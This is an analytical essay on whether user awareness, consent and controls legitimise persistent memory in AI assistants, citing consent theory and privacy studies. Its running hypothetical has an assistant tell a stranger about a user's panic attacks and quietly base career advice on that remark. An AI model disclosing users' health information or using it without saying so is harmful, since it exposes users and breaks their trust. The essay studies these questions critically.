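# Does user awareness suffice to legitimize persistent memory in AI assistants?

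## How AI assistants remember, and why awareness is offered as the justification

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini used to start every conversation from scratch. They now store information about their users, called persistent memory, and use it in later conversations. Someone who told ChatGPT in spring that she doesn't eat meat can ask for a week of dinners in autumn and get vegetarian ones. This is convenient, but it also gives a company a growing record of her work, family, health and worries, which the assistant uses when it advises her or acts on her behalf. Providers respond that users know about memory and can control it.

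Suppose a woman asks an assistant for help with a ten-minute talk. She mentions that she has had panic attacks and wants a script to fall back on if one starts. The talk goes well and she forgets the chat. Months later she asks whether to apply for a job leading a team, and the assistant suggests a quieter specialist post without explaining why. When she asks which running watch to buy, it recommends a more expensive model that tracks stress. Then she tells it to decline an invitation to speak at a conference, and in its reply it tells the organiser that she has panic attacks.

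### From a remark to an action

The application keeps its notes about her outside the underlying model, which doesn't need to learn anything about her. The lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers set by training, almost never change because of what one user types. Controls are possible because a company can look up, correct or delete a database entry far more easily than something a model absorbed in training.

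The user can ask the assistant to remember something, or the software can pick out a detail unprompted. It then stores the detail as a separate note or merges it into a profile with facts such as the user's job and city. Merging takes some judgment about how new information affects old information. In Loomba and Leong's example, if a user moves from Delhi to Chicago, the system should stop recommending restaurants in Delhi but perhaps keep the fact that the user once lived there.

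When a later request arrives, the software searches its store for entries that seem relevant, often using embeddings, which are numerical representations that let it match texts by meaning. A request for dinner ideas can bring up a gluten allergy that the user didn't mention in the request. The software adds the entries it finds and the new message to the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers or takes an action. The action can be as small as a web search, which ChatGPT may word using a remembered location or diet, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

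Mistakes made early in this chain persist. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system wrongly infers that the user no longer has the allergy, saves that inference, and bases later food recommendations on it. The remark about panic attacks could be misread in a similar way, with "has had panic attacks" becoming "avoids public speaking". The woman never said that, and she was in fact preparing a talk. The false memory would distort career advice more than her actual words would.

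### Saved memories and background synthesis

ChatGPT's memory has gone through three designs since 2024, and *Dreaming*, OpenAI's post on the newest one, describes them all. The April 2024 version used saved memories, which were short, separate notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT lost whatever it had not written down and that the notes became outdated. In one of its examples, a user back home in California asks for takeaway and gets a list of places open at 5:19 a.m. in Singapore.

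In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of what it calls "dreaming", an automatic background process that reads many past chats and builds an updated picture of the user. For about a year it supplemented the saved notes. In June 2026 the company launched a new architecture built on dreaming. It had cut the computing needed to serve free users roughly fivefold, and it announced that they would start getting the new system within weeks. After a user's trip, the system rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026". It can also gather from earlier travel chats that someone likes wildlife photography, quiet dinners and hotels with strong air conditioning, and use those preferences to plan a few free days in Singapore. The user doesn't have to ask it to remember any of this.

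This change in design matters for awareness. ChatGPT writes a saved memory during a chat with the user, and she can find it in a list. With background synthesis, ChatGPT's picture of her can change between visits, and she can inspect only a summary of it, which OpenAI describes as a high-level view that may omit details. She can therefore know that ChatGPT has a memory and still be wrong about what is in it.

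Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction, from a synthesis of the user's chats to individual topics that the user can open. An older version of Claude's memory, which a small number of organisations still use, rewrites the synthesis every 24 hours. The current version saves topics during the conversation. Claude still selects topics without being told to, so a topic's presence on the list doesn't show that the user asked Claude to save it.

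### What the three assistants do by default

Anthropic is the most explicit about whether memory starts on or off. *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, its help page as of late November 2026, states that memory is on by default for the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans. For workplace accounts, memory starts on for each member in most organisations created since 31 October 2026, but in older ones it stays off until the member turns it on.

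OpenAI explains at length how to switch ChatGPT's memory off, but its general help page does not state whether memory starts on. The technology site BGR reported in September 2025 that memory was on by default in every market except the EU. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announced a memory setting for Gemini that is on by default there. On a help page from March 2026, Google asked eligible users to opt in separately to letting Gemini draw on their Gmail, photos or search history, and to choose which apps to connect.

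The three differ most on health. Claude does not store health, religion, politics and similar topics unless the user turns on a setting for them, and it then shows a notice each time it saves such information. By default, the remark about panic attacks should therefore stay out of Claude's memory, but it would remain in the chat history, where Claude's separate search feature could find it on paid plans. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it. Google similarly warns in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying questions and answers that, with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise its responses.

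The table sets out the main controls as the companies describe them. Whether they work as described is a separate matter.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing what it keeps | Summary that may omit details; list of notes in the older version | List of topics, each open to reading | Summary sorted by category, with a history of changes |
| Correcting an item | Edit the summary or a saved memory, or tell ChatGPT | Edit the topic, or tell Claude | Edit the summary |
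| Keeping one chat out of memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat, or memory off before the first message | Temporary chat |
| Deleting the original chat | A separate saved memory can survive | Memory entries survive | Stops Gemini using that chat to personalise |
| Switching off | Past chats remain, and ChatGPT can draw on them if memory comes back on | Pause keeps the memory; reset erases it | Memory setting on or off |

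Knowing how deletion works in one assistant can mislead users about another. Google recommends deleting an old chat to stop Gemini from using it, but deleting a chat in ChatGPT can leave a note behind, as OpenAI warned in 2024 in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

Google also released Gemini's memory summary well after the memory feature itself. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reported its release on 10 November 2026, officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan. Keverenge found it working on a free account abroad, in the browser but not in the mobile app. Under the official terms, a British user could have had memory on since the spring and still have no summary to view.

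### The justification and its terms

The companies defend memory in similar language. Anthropic titled its 2026 announcement *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Google told British users that the setting was on by default "but you remain in control". *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's April 2025 notice inside ChatGPT, which read, "Want to change what it knows about you? Just ask."

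Gaertner distrusts this language. When OpenAI announced the feature in February 2024, it promised to save people from repeating information. By April 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was writing of systems that "get to know you over your life". Gaertner argues that people associate being known with friends, and that a friend forgets, misremembers and checks in, whereas a log does none of these things. That seems half right. Dreaming does revise its picture of the user, and the sponge-cake case is a kind of misremembering, but the software may well not check in. A friend who had begun to think of the woman as someone who avoids public speaking would probably say so, and she could correct them.

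Notice is what the provider tells the user about a practice. Users are aware of memory when they know that it exists, what it holds and how the assistant uses it. Someone can read a notice and still lack this awareness. In June 2026, OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* described saved memories as details the user had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. By late October, the main help page added that ChatGPT may also save useful context on its own. A user who had read only the June page would have had no reason to look for notes she never requested.

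Consent is an informed and voluntary act of permission. A person can be aware of something, such as a neighbour's noise, without permitting it. Controls are the settings and commands that let a user see, correct, delete, limit or switch off memory. A user may never find the controls that exist, or she may be fully aware of a memory she cannot change.

These are meant to establish that memory is legitimate, meaning morally permissible towards the user, so that she has no justified complaint that the provider has wronged her. Legality is a different question, though companies often use the same words for both. Google names consent as its legal ground for Gemini's Memory under EU and UK data protection law, yet it announced the setting in Britain as on by default. It is far from obvious that a user who leaves a default setting on has given permission in the moral sense.

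### Three positions

It is hard to deny that awareness is necessary, at least for anything a user would mind the assistant remembering. If the woman didn't know that the assistant had kept her remark, she had no chance to object, to withhold it or to discount the career advice it influenced. This shows that secret memory is wrong, but it doesn't follow that making users aware of memory is enough to make it acceptable. Much of the public defence of memory gets its appeal from conflating these two claims.

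Some people would still say that awareness is enough, and their view is stronger than its critics tend to admit. People don't ask permission to remember what they hear, and a colleague who learns of the panic attacks and keeps them in mind when a job comes up is being considerate. On this view, if the woman knows that the assistant works this way and keeps confiding in it, she seems to have no grounds for complaint. But she may know and object, yet have no way to avoid it except by giving up a tool she is now expected to have for her work.

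Adding working controls meets that reply, and the companies roughly take this position, since none of the three appeals to awareness alone. On this view, she could have opened the summary, seen the note and deleted it, so if she left it there, the assistant may use it. The position also respects people who want to be remembered. Anthropic lets users turn on memory of sensitive topics if they are tired of re-explaining them, and someone with panic attacks might well want that. A rule that kept health out of memory altogether would take that choice away from her. But the argument holds only if the controls work. If the summary leaves out the note while the model goes on using it, she never had the chance to see and delete it.

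The most demanding position holds that neither awareness nor controls are enough unless the provider also has duties that bind it whatever the user knew or clicked. This position is easiest to defend in the case of the message to the conference organiser. Google warns that Gemini, when it carries out a task, will share necessary information with third parties, including things the user may find sensitive, and that users should supervise it closely. Someone who accepts the controls view can say that the woman was warned, but a defender of duties will say that the assistant should have asked her before telling a stranger about her health, and that no earlier warning removes that obligation. The career advice and the watch are harder cases, because the information never left the conversation and she may have been glad of the help. A defender of duties has to explain what she could still complain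 of in those cases, without treating her as incapable of deciding what she wants an assistant to know.

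## What consent must include before it can make a practice legitimate

The defence from awareness and controls is an appeal to consent. On this view, the woman knew about the memory, could have changed it and kept using the assistant, so she agreed to it. Whether that follows depends on what consent does and what giving it requires.

### Moral magic

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. A neighbour who takes your car is stealing it unless you agreed to lend it to him, and surgery would be an assault on a patient who hadn't agreed to it. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (1996) compares this power to promising: a promise creates obligations for the person who makes it, and consent creates rights for other people. But consent covers only what the person agreed to. A neighbour who borrowed your car for an afternoon's shopping has no right to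 rent it out.

Hurd's later essay, *The Normative Force of Consent* (2024), examines eight accounts of where consent's normative force comes from. On two of them, consent only stops the person who gave it from complaining afterwards, and the act may still be a serious wrong. On the other six, it removes an obligation the other party would otherwise have had, although the act may need more than consent to be moral. A provider that wants to call memory legitimate needs consent that removes an obligation. A user who clicked "agree" may have lost her standing to object, but that doesn't show that the company treated her properly.

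### The standard conditions

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, list five elements of informed consent on which the medical, legal and philosophical literature largely agrees. The person is told what the other party proposes to do, understands it, acts voluntarily, is competent to decide, and consents by giving permission.

Faden and Beauchamp don't accept the list as a definition. A doctor about to have an operation may need no disclosure, because she already knows what will happen. For Faden and Beauchamp, consent requires a person to authorise something intentionally, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. This helps providers a little, since a user who learned about memory from a friend or a newspaper doesn't need to have read the notice.

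Defenders of persistent memory now offer something close to the account of informed consent in an influential early article by Waltz and Scheuneman, which analysed it as awareness plus assent, in the absence of duress. Faden and Beauchamp answer that people can assent without authorising anything. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal goes along with it but doesn't give permission. To authorise is to use one's own authority to give someone else the right to act, and to take on some responsibility for what they then do. A user's awareness of memory supplies, at best, the understanding that consent requires. It doesn't make the user's choice voluntary, and it isn't an act of permission.

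A user's silence is poor evidence of consent, even if consent is only a state of mind. Most jurisdictions define legal consent that way, according to Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), a reference site on legal concepts. The site itself favours the view that consent is something a person communicates, because "I consented to the operation, but I didn't tell anyone" sounds odd. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, points out that people who don't object may have failed to notice what was happening, or may be idle, cynical or afraid of the consequences of objecting. A good guess about what someone wants can't replace consent either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study meant to help assistants use memories in the ways people prefer, warns against treating a predicted preference as consent to collect, keep or disclose anything.

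Someone can also consent in this sense without satisfying the rules for consent. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a well-informed nineteen-year-old who agrees to give her injured twin a kidney in a state where people must be twenty-one to consent to surgery. She has authorised the operation, but her authorisation has no legal effect. Online, the reverse is probably more common: people satisfy the rules by ticking a box but authorise very little.

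### Uses that nobody has specified

The woman mentioned her panic attacks to get a script. She didn't thereby agree to whatever the assistant later does with the remark. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), O'Neill explains that people consent to a description of what will happen, and may not accept another description that follows from it. Some parents at Alder Hey Hospital in England had agreed to the removal of tissue, then objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were right as a point of logic.

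Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, found much the same problem when they interviewed twelve disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. The assistant treats a need that someone states for one task as a standing attribute and applies it to every task. One participant had mentioned that carers prepare things in the morning. Now, whenever the assistant suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the carers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no carer is there. The interviewer asked this participant about a control on each message to set whether the assistant remembers it. The participant didn't want one, because nobody can say in advance when a fact will be relevant.

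The word "memory" covers several permissions, so a single switch with that label can't record which of them a person has given. *What should AI forget?* (2026) asks whether an assistant could have information for the task at hand while rules keep it out of persistent memory. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, one participant accepted being remembered but wanted the companion to ask before using what it remembered. Another cared more about being able to mark information as outdated or wrong.

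The terms can also change after a user agrees to them. In *Murky Consent*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2024) cites an analysis of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved the right to change their terms unilaterally. Solove compares agreeing to such terms to signing a blank cheque.

### Inferences the user never stated

Another participant in the study by Taheri and colleagues is blind but doesn't recall telling ChatGPT so directly, and thinks it inferred this from uploaded material. The researchers call an inferred attribute a disclosure that the sender never made. Inferences can start from very little information. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who declines an AI agent's suggestion to go for a run. The agent may learn something about the user's physical state from the refusal.

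*Memory Beyond Recall* (2026) describes a system with a layer that stores patterns inferred about how a user thinks. The paper acknowledges that connecting separate parts of a person's life may feel invasive even if she volunteered every fact. It recommends keeping the layer off for new users until they consent to an itemised list of the patterns inferred so far. This is a serious attempt to make consent specific, but the system must infer some patterns before it can list them for approval.

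Storage can also change the information itself. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), which deals with memory formats that can include a score for emotional intensity, argues that a user who discloses a fact hasn't necessarily consented to having it turned into a permanent, searchable score. It proposes asking for that permission separately, partly because someone who reads a high score later might take it for a clinical finding. The woman might let an assistant keep "has had panic attacks" but object to "anxiety: 0.9".

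### People who never agreed

Suppose she also mentioned, while preparing the talk, that a friend takes medication for panic attacks. The assistant may then hold a record of the friend's health without the friend's consent. Such records are hard to avoid. OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of a preference that ChatGPT should follow, and following it over time requires keeping some record of Stan.

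*MemUse* (2026) had consent from 40 users to publish months of conversations with an assistant, and told participants to share only what they were comfortable releasing. It still screened the chats for names, workplaces and contact details, including those of third parties. A working assistant can't remove personal details as easily as a research team can before publication, because a detail like "my sister can't eat gluten" is what makes its memory useful when the sister comes to dinner.

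Medicine has long faced this problem. Patients describe their relatives' illnesses without asking the relatives, and a young person's positive test for Huntington's disease can show that a parent with no symptoms will develop it. O'Neill concludes that informed consent can't be necessary for all ethical medical practice. That seems right, and it means the woman can talk about her friend without doing anything wrong. But it also means that her consent isn't what makes it acceptable for a company to keep the friend's details, since she can waive only her own complaint.

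*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes another way one person's consent exposes others, which it calls the tyranny of the minority. The retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had joined its baby registry, found the shopping habits that went with pregnancy, and then looked for those habits in customers who had told it nothing. A memory provider could expose strangers in the same way if it looked for patterns across many users' memories, though one user's memory alone doesn't have this effect.

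### Contextual integrity and the limits of notice

If consent can't settle what happens to the friend's information, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers another standard. Her paper *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) describes the norms that govern a flow of information in terms of the people involved (whom the information is about, who sends it and who receives it), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the constraints under which it moves. Even without consulting a consent form, patients accept that a doctor may pass their details to a specialist, but they would be shocked to find that the doctor had sold the same details to a marketing company.

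In the woman's case, the theory is clearest about the conference organiser. She told the assistant about her health to get help with a talk, and the assistant told a stranger, which changed both the recipient and the purpose. The theory also gives the friend some protection, because it is ordinary to mention a friend's illness when asking for advice but usually not to pass the diagnosis on to someone else.

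The career advice is harder to judge because the information went back to the woman herself. The transmission principle changed, from what Taheri and colleagues describe as ephemeral and limited to persistent and general. It is unclear whether this breaks a norm, because norms for assistants are still unsettled. Six of their twelve participants found it easier to tell an assistant about a disability than to tell people, because they thought of the assistant as a helper that doesn't judge. Three thought of the company instead, and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. Two participants said they would accept an assistant bringing up an old disclosure if it was relevant, and one of them also wanted the assistant to say what information it was using. Suggesting a quieter job arguably meets the first condition, but it fails the second because the assistant never said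 what the suggestion was based on.

Nissenbaum thinks providers can't settle such doubts in advance by writing a better notice, because of what she calls the transparency paradox. A notice that covers every practice and exception is too long and complicated to understand, and one as brief as a nutrition label leaves out details that would affect people's choice. She and Barocas add that no notice can describe uses that nobody has thought of yet. For example, "We remember useful details to give you better answers" is short and true, but it wouldn't have led the woman to expect advice against managing a team.

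Still, the paradox mostly concerns notice given beforehand, and Nissenbaum developed it for online advertising, where a changing set of firms shares data out of users' sight. An assistant can explain itself at the moment of use: "I'm suggesting this partly because you told me about panic attacks in March." That sentence is both simple and faithful. It comes too late to get her permission to keep the remark, but it would let her reject this use of it, and a provider could avoid much of the paradox this way.

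### The case for open-ended consent

The argument so far may seem to rule out open-ended consent, which people give all the time. A new employee doesn't know what her manager will ask of her next spring. A patient can't foresee what her family doctor will later infer from something she mentions now, and would find it tiresome to approve each inference. People confide in friends partly so that their friends will keep what they say in mind. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a person can authorise broadly as well as narrowly, and that a patient can even autonomously hand all medical decisions to a physician. So it seems the woman could say "remember what I tell you and use your judgment", and mean it.

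Seven participants in the disability study welcomed an assistant that carried information forward, because it saved them from explaining themselves again. For someone who types slowly, this is more an accessibility aid than a convenience. Requiring new, specific permission every time would put the work back on them.

O'Neill provides the theory behind this reply. She argues that consent can never be fully specific, because a description can always include more detail, and that forms with more boxes often protect the institution better than the patient. In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (2007), she and Neil Manson treat consent as a way of waiving particular obligations, and deny that more specific consent is always better. For O'Neill, the purpose of consent is to give reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. A modest amount of accurate information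 can provide that assurance if the person can easily get more at any time and can withdraw permission.

On paper, memory fits this model better than much of medicine does. A ChatGPT user who wants more detail than the summary gives can ask about a particular area. She can also delete an item later, whereas nobody, as O'Neill remarks, can have an appendix put back. Providers' best argument is probably that someone who is free to look further and to stop has a real say over what happens, even if she never foresaw memory's less visible use.

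However, O'Neill requires the further information to be accurate and reliably available, and in her article on genetic data she asks for simple ways to check that what people agreed to is what happens, and that what they didn't agree to doesn't. A summary that may omit details doesn't meet that standard. Withdrawing consent doesn't undo every effect either, since deleting the note wouldn't reopen a job application that the woman had decided against, or unsend the message to the organiser. O'Neill also denies that consent is ever the only ethical consideration, calling it "one tip of the ethical iceberg". Wilson (2007), in *Is respect for autonomy defensible?*, accepts her criticisms of the usual appeal to autonomy but finds her replacement for it inadequate.

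The comparison with doctors also has a weakness. Nissenbaum argues that patients sign forms they barely understand because they trust the training, licensing boards, professional codes and peer oversight behind them. She and Barocas add that in research, reviewers judge whether the risks are worthwhile before anyone is asked to sign. A doctor's broad authority also has a fairly definite purpose, the patient's health, whereas the assistant used one remark for a speech, a job and a watch, and the company behind it has commercial interests in some of those uses. A defender can fairly answer that friends have no licensing board either, though the woman could more easily discover and correct a friend's mistaken picture of her.

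### Murky consent

Solove thinks the law is wrong to treat consent as either present or absent. American privacy law mostly infers it from a person's failure to opt out. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) relies on an affirmative act when consent is the legal basis. Solove considers this far better, but still not enough to show that the person understood the risks. He writes that after more than twenty-five years of studying privacy, he can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. But he doesn't want to abandon consent and leave every decision to regulators, because some people gladly trade data for a service, and respecting their autonomy means letting them do so.

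Solove proposes "murky consent", a middle state between full consent and none. It gives a company a weak, restricted licence to use data, which carries legal duties and which a regulator could find invalid at any time. Resting even a weak licence on what Solove himself calls a fiction is somewhat awkward, because if people haven't really agreed, it is unclear why the company may use their data at all.

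Solove's idea of murky consent works better for memory if the murkiness varies from item to item, which goes beyond his own account. A user who types "remember that I'm vegetarian" has come close to full consent, at least for meal suggestions. A user who reads a note the assistant saved unasked, and doesn't delete it, has given weaker consent. Users have given almost no permission for an inference that background synthesis drew from dozens of chats and left out of the summary. The less a user has done to permit a use, the less the assistant should be free to do with the information, especially where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

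### The conditions and the panic-attack remark

In a version of the story that favours the provider, the woman had read a short, honest notice before she asked for help with the talk. It explained that the assistant remembers useful details and uses them in later answers and tasks. Memory was on by default, and she left it on.

The disclosure was adequate for some of what followed. It gave readers reason to expect personalised shopping suggestions, so it more or less covered the watch. But it gave them little reason to expect that a line in a request for a script could count against a job application, and none to expect that the assistant might pass health information to a stranger.

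She understood less than the notice contained. She knew that the assistant remembered things, but she had forgotten this chat, so she couldn't connect it with the quieter post. If the system had turned her remark into "avoids public speaking", she was also mistaken about the basis for the advice, and knowing more about memory in general would not have corrected that mistake.

The user's consent was fairly voluntary. Solove reports that European guidance treats consent as invalid if a person will suffer negative consequences for refusing. The user could have switched memory off and kept the assistant, though she would have had to repeat herself now and then. That would be a greater burden for someone who needs the assistant to remember a disability.

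We have no reason to doubt the woman's competence, even though she has a history of panic attacks. O'Neill observes that medicine often asks for consent when people are weak and distressed. A user typing for help in the middle of an attack would also struggle to think about storage, but the woman was planning ahead.

The provider's case is weakest on the act of permission. When she asked for a script, she permitted the assistant to use her remark to write it. Beyond that, she only left a default setting unchanged. The GDPR does not accept a pre-ticked box as consent, and a setting that starts on looks much like one. If she had later opened her list of memories, read the note and kept it, she would have given an ambiguous kind of permission. That would probably be enough for the watch, and perhaps for the career advice if the assistant had said what it was relying on. It would not cover the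 message to the organiser, because the assistant needed her agreement to that specific disclosure.

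## Where notice and consent have failed

That version of the story assumed the woman had read the notice, and most people don't. Websites, hospitals and advisers have relied on notice and consent for decades, so there is plenty of evidence on whether people read a notice, understand it, choose freely, use controls well and discount advice from someone with an interest in it. None of this research involved an assistant that remembers, and some of the failures carry over to persistent memory much more readily than others.

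### Reading

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated that an American internet user would need 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, to read the privacy policy of every site she visited. At the time, people spent about 72 minutes a day online. The median policy among 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Audience figures for March 2008 suggested that users visited about 59 sites a month at work and 112 at home. McDonald and Cranor multiplied these figures by twelve, then kept only 66% of the work total and 74% of the home total to avoid counting the same site repeatedly, which left 1,462 sites a year.

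The number of sites is the least certain part of the estimate. The percentages come from comparing a week's browsing with a month's, and people probably return to the same sites more over a whole year, so 1,462 may be too high. McDonald and Cranor suspect it is too low, because 25 people in another study visited an average of 390 different sites in about 105 days. Their conclusion also gives 201 hours, while their calculation gives 244. Even if the true figure were half as large, reading every policy would still be hopeless. Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, quotes Cranor, who studies such policies, as saying that she doesn't spend 244 hours a year reading them either.

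The estimate is a weaker objection to relying on notice and consent for persistent memory than for the web. Someone who uses one assistant has only one provider's pages to read, and ten minutes a year is hardly an unfair burden. But she brings habits from the web, where the only practical option is to skip such pages.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 undergraduates to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network, supposedly to evaluate it before launch. About three quarters chose a quick-join button that skipped the privacy policy. Everyone had to open the terms of service, which would take around 16 minutes to read, but half the students spent 14 seconds or less on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment.

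Although 98% of the students missed these clauses, 7% turned the terms down, so most of those who refused must have had some other reason. UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox* (2016), an article from the University of Connecticut, was not quite right in reporting that 98% agreed to the clauses.

Older people behaved in much the same way. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, ran a similar test on 500 Americans aged 50 and over, an age group that often reports strong concern about privacy. Of the participants, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ".

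The people who signed had some reason not to worry. They had little at stake in a trial account, and no court would enforce a clause demanding a kidney. Signing unread terms can be a reasonable bet that judges, regulators or journalists will catch the outrageous ones. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the data-sharing clause, which was unwelcome without being absurd. The uses of memory that might bother the woman, such as in career advice, are just as ordinary, and no judge is going to strike them down.

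### Understanding

Patients get far more help with consent than website users do, and they still misunderstand much of what they agree to. *Quality of Informed Consent in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Joffe, Cook and colleagues, 2001) reports questionnaire responses from 207 patients who had recently joined a cancer trial. Ninety per cent were satisfied with the consent process, and most considered themselves well informed. Yet 74% didn't recognise that the treatment was non-standard, 70% that it was unproven, and 63% that taking part might add to their risk. A quarter didn't recognise that the main purpose of trials is to benefit future patients.

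Some of them may have understood these things when they signed and forgotten them later, or their answers may have reflected what they hoped more than what they believed. Even so, people who feel informed can be badly mistaken, which is a reason to be careful with any survey in which users say they feel in control of a memory feature.

Anyone can grasp that an assistant remembers what she tells it, and a defender of memory could argue that this makes it unlike a clinical trial, which is complicated. But the patients also understood the basic fact that they were in a trial. Many of them missed what it meant for their own treatment, and the woman similarly knew about memory but didn't see what it meant for the quieter job.

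More encouragingly, patients in the survey knew more if they had read the form carefully, if a nurse had been present, or if they hadn't signed at the first discussion. These are only correlations, and careful readers probably differ from other patients in many ways, but having time and having someone to ask plausibly both help. A notice in a settings menu offers neither, but an assistant could answer questions about its own memory, which would improve on most consent forms if the answers were accurate.

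### Choosing

Cookie banners provide the best evidence on choice, because researchers can move one button and see how people's choices change. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often so that advertisers can recognise her on other sites. European law requires her consent for any cookies the site doesn't need in order to work.

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested different cookie banners on 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site. One had a checkbox for each category of cookie, such as analytics and marketing. Among visitors who either accepted everything or refused everything, 83.55% accepted when the boxes started ticked, and 0.16% when they started empty.

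Those percentages exaggerate the effect, because most visitors ignored the banner. Of all visitors shown pre-ticked boxes, about 30% on phones and 10% on computers accepted everything, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of those shown empty boxes. Utz and colleagues also obtained records of three million decisions from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to websites. The corresponding rates in those records were 98.84% and 5.59%, but the websites had chosen their own defaults, so other differences between them may have contributed to the gap.

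The banner's wording mattered much less. Telling visitors that the site "collects your data" instead of "uses cookies" changed their behavior only slightly, and adding a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined the consent banners on 680 websites popular in Britain. Only 11.8% met three minimum legal conditions: visitors had to agree by a clear act, could refuse as easily as accept, and found no boxes already ticked. Half had no "reject all" button. News sites seem no better. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a manual inspection that found dark patterns, or manipulative designs, in the consent notices of 297 out of 300 news outlets.

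Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed consent pop-ups during their normal browsing. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though people could still refuse on a later page. Participants chose particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers. They hardly ever gave the specific consent that the GDPR requires, even though they were mostly young and university-educated and should have found it easier than most people.

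Forty people is a small sample, and a newer, larger experiment found a weaker effect. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied the consent banners that 563 Americans saw, first on 20 assigned sites and then during a week of ordinary browsing. Hiding "reject all" behind an extra click cut refusals from 24% to about 6% on the assigned sites, and from 14% to about 5% in ordinary browsing. But acceptance rose by only eight points on the assigned sites and five in ordinary browsing, since some people closed the banner or chose individual categories instead.

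Changing the order or colour of the buttons changed acceptance by less than four points. Utz and colleagues had found a larger effect from colour, but on a banner whose only button was "Accept". The effect of the extra click is therefore fairly well established, while the importance of colour is disputed.

Farronato and colleagues also report a result that favours companies. When the banner displayed all the options plainly, people accepted all cookies 61 to 65% of the time. Anyone arguing that nobody wants tracking, or that most people are happy with it, has to explain both this result and the 0.16% from Germany.

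Many people probably have no settled preference about cookies and click whatever gets rid of the banner. In a small survey by Utz and colleagues, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on a banner said they did so because it annoyed them. If that is typical, the clicks are better evidence of how people react to the banner than of what they have permitted.

Farronato and colleagues estimate that if every site must ask separately, users do best with plain buttons and a default of acceptance for anyone who closes the consent banner without choosing. A provider could defend turning memory on by default in the same way, arguing that if most people would want it, they shouldn't all have to ask for it.

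That is a decent argument about convenience but not about permission, and people can misunderstand what the default is. In the experiment, 52.2% of participants believed that closing the banner would reject cookies, but on most American sites closing it accepts them.

### Controlling

Giving people more control to help them make better choices may lead them to take more risks. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) asked students to answer questions, some of them intrusive, for profiles on a new campus networking site. They told some students that every profile would be published, and others that a random half would be. Students in the second group faced half the risk of exposure but were less willing to answer.

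In a further experiment, some participants could tick a box to permit publication of their answers, while others were told that answering a question counted as permission. People with the box disclosed more. Brandimarte and colleagues think that people attend to whether they control the release of information and neglect what others may do with it afterwards, which no participant controlled. They call this the control paradox, in which a protective feature can leave people more exposed if it makes them relax enough.

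The results of these experiments could have other explanations. The random draw may have put students off because it seemed odd, or because it made them think about publication at all. Someone with a working delete button can also sensibly disclose more than someone without one, and may get better help as a result. The paradox is a problem when a control covers less than the person thinks it does.

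A user who is told that she controls what an assistant remembers may confide more freely, but deleting a note doesn't undo advice or actions the assistant has already based on it. She may also feel reassured by controls she never opens. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a study of a cookie banner in which 68% of visitors ignored or closed it and only 0.4% looked at the detailed settings. Memory settings may attract more interest because they concern things people have actually said, so these figures show that controls can go unused but don't predict how often people will use memory controls.

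### Taking advice from someone with an interest

People who know that an adviser has a conflict of interest may still be unable to correct for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of jars of coins after a brief look from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had studied the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

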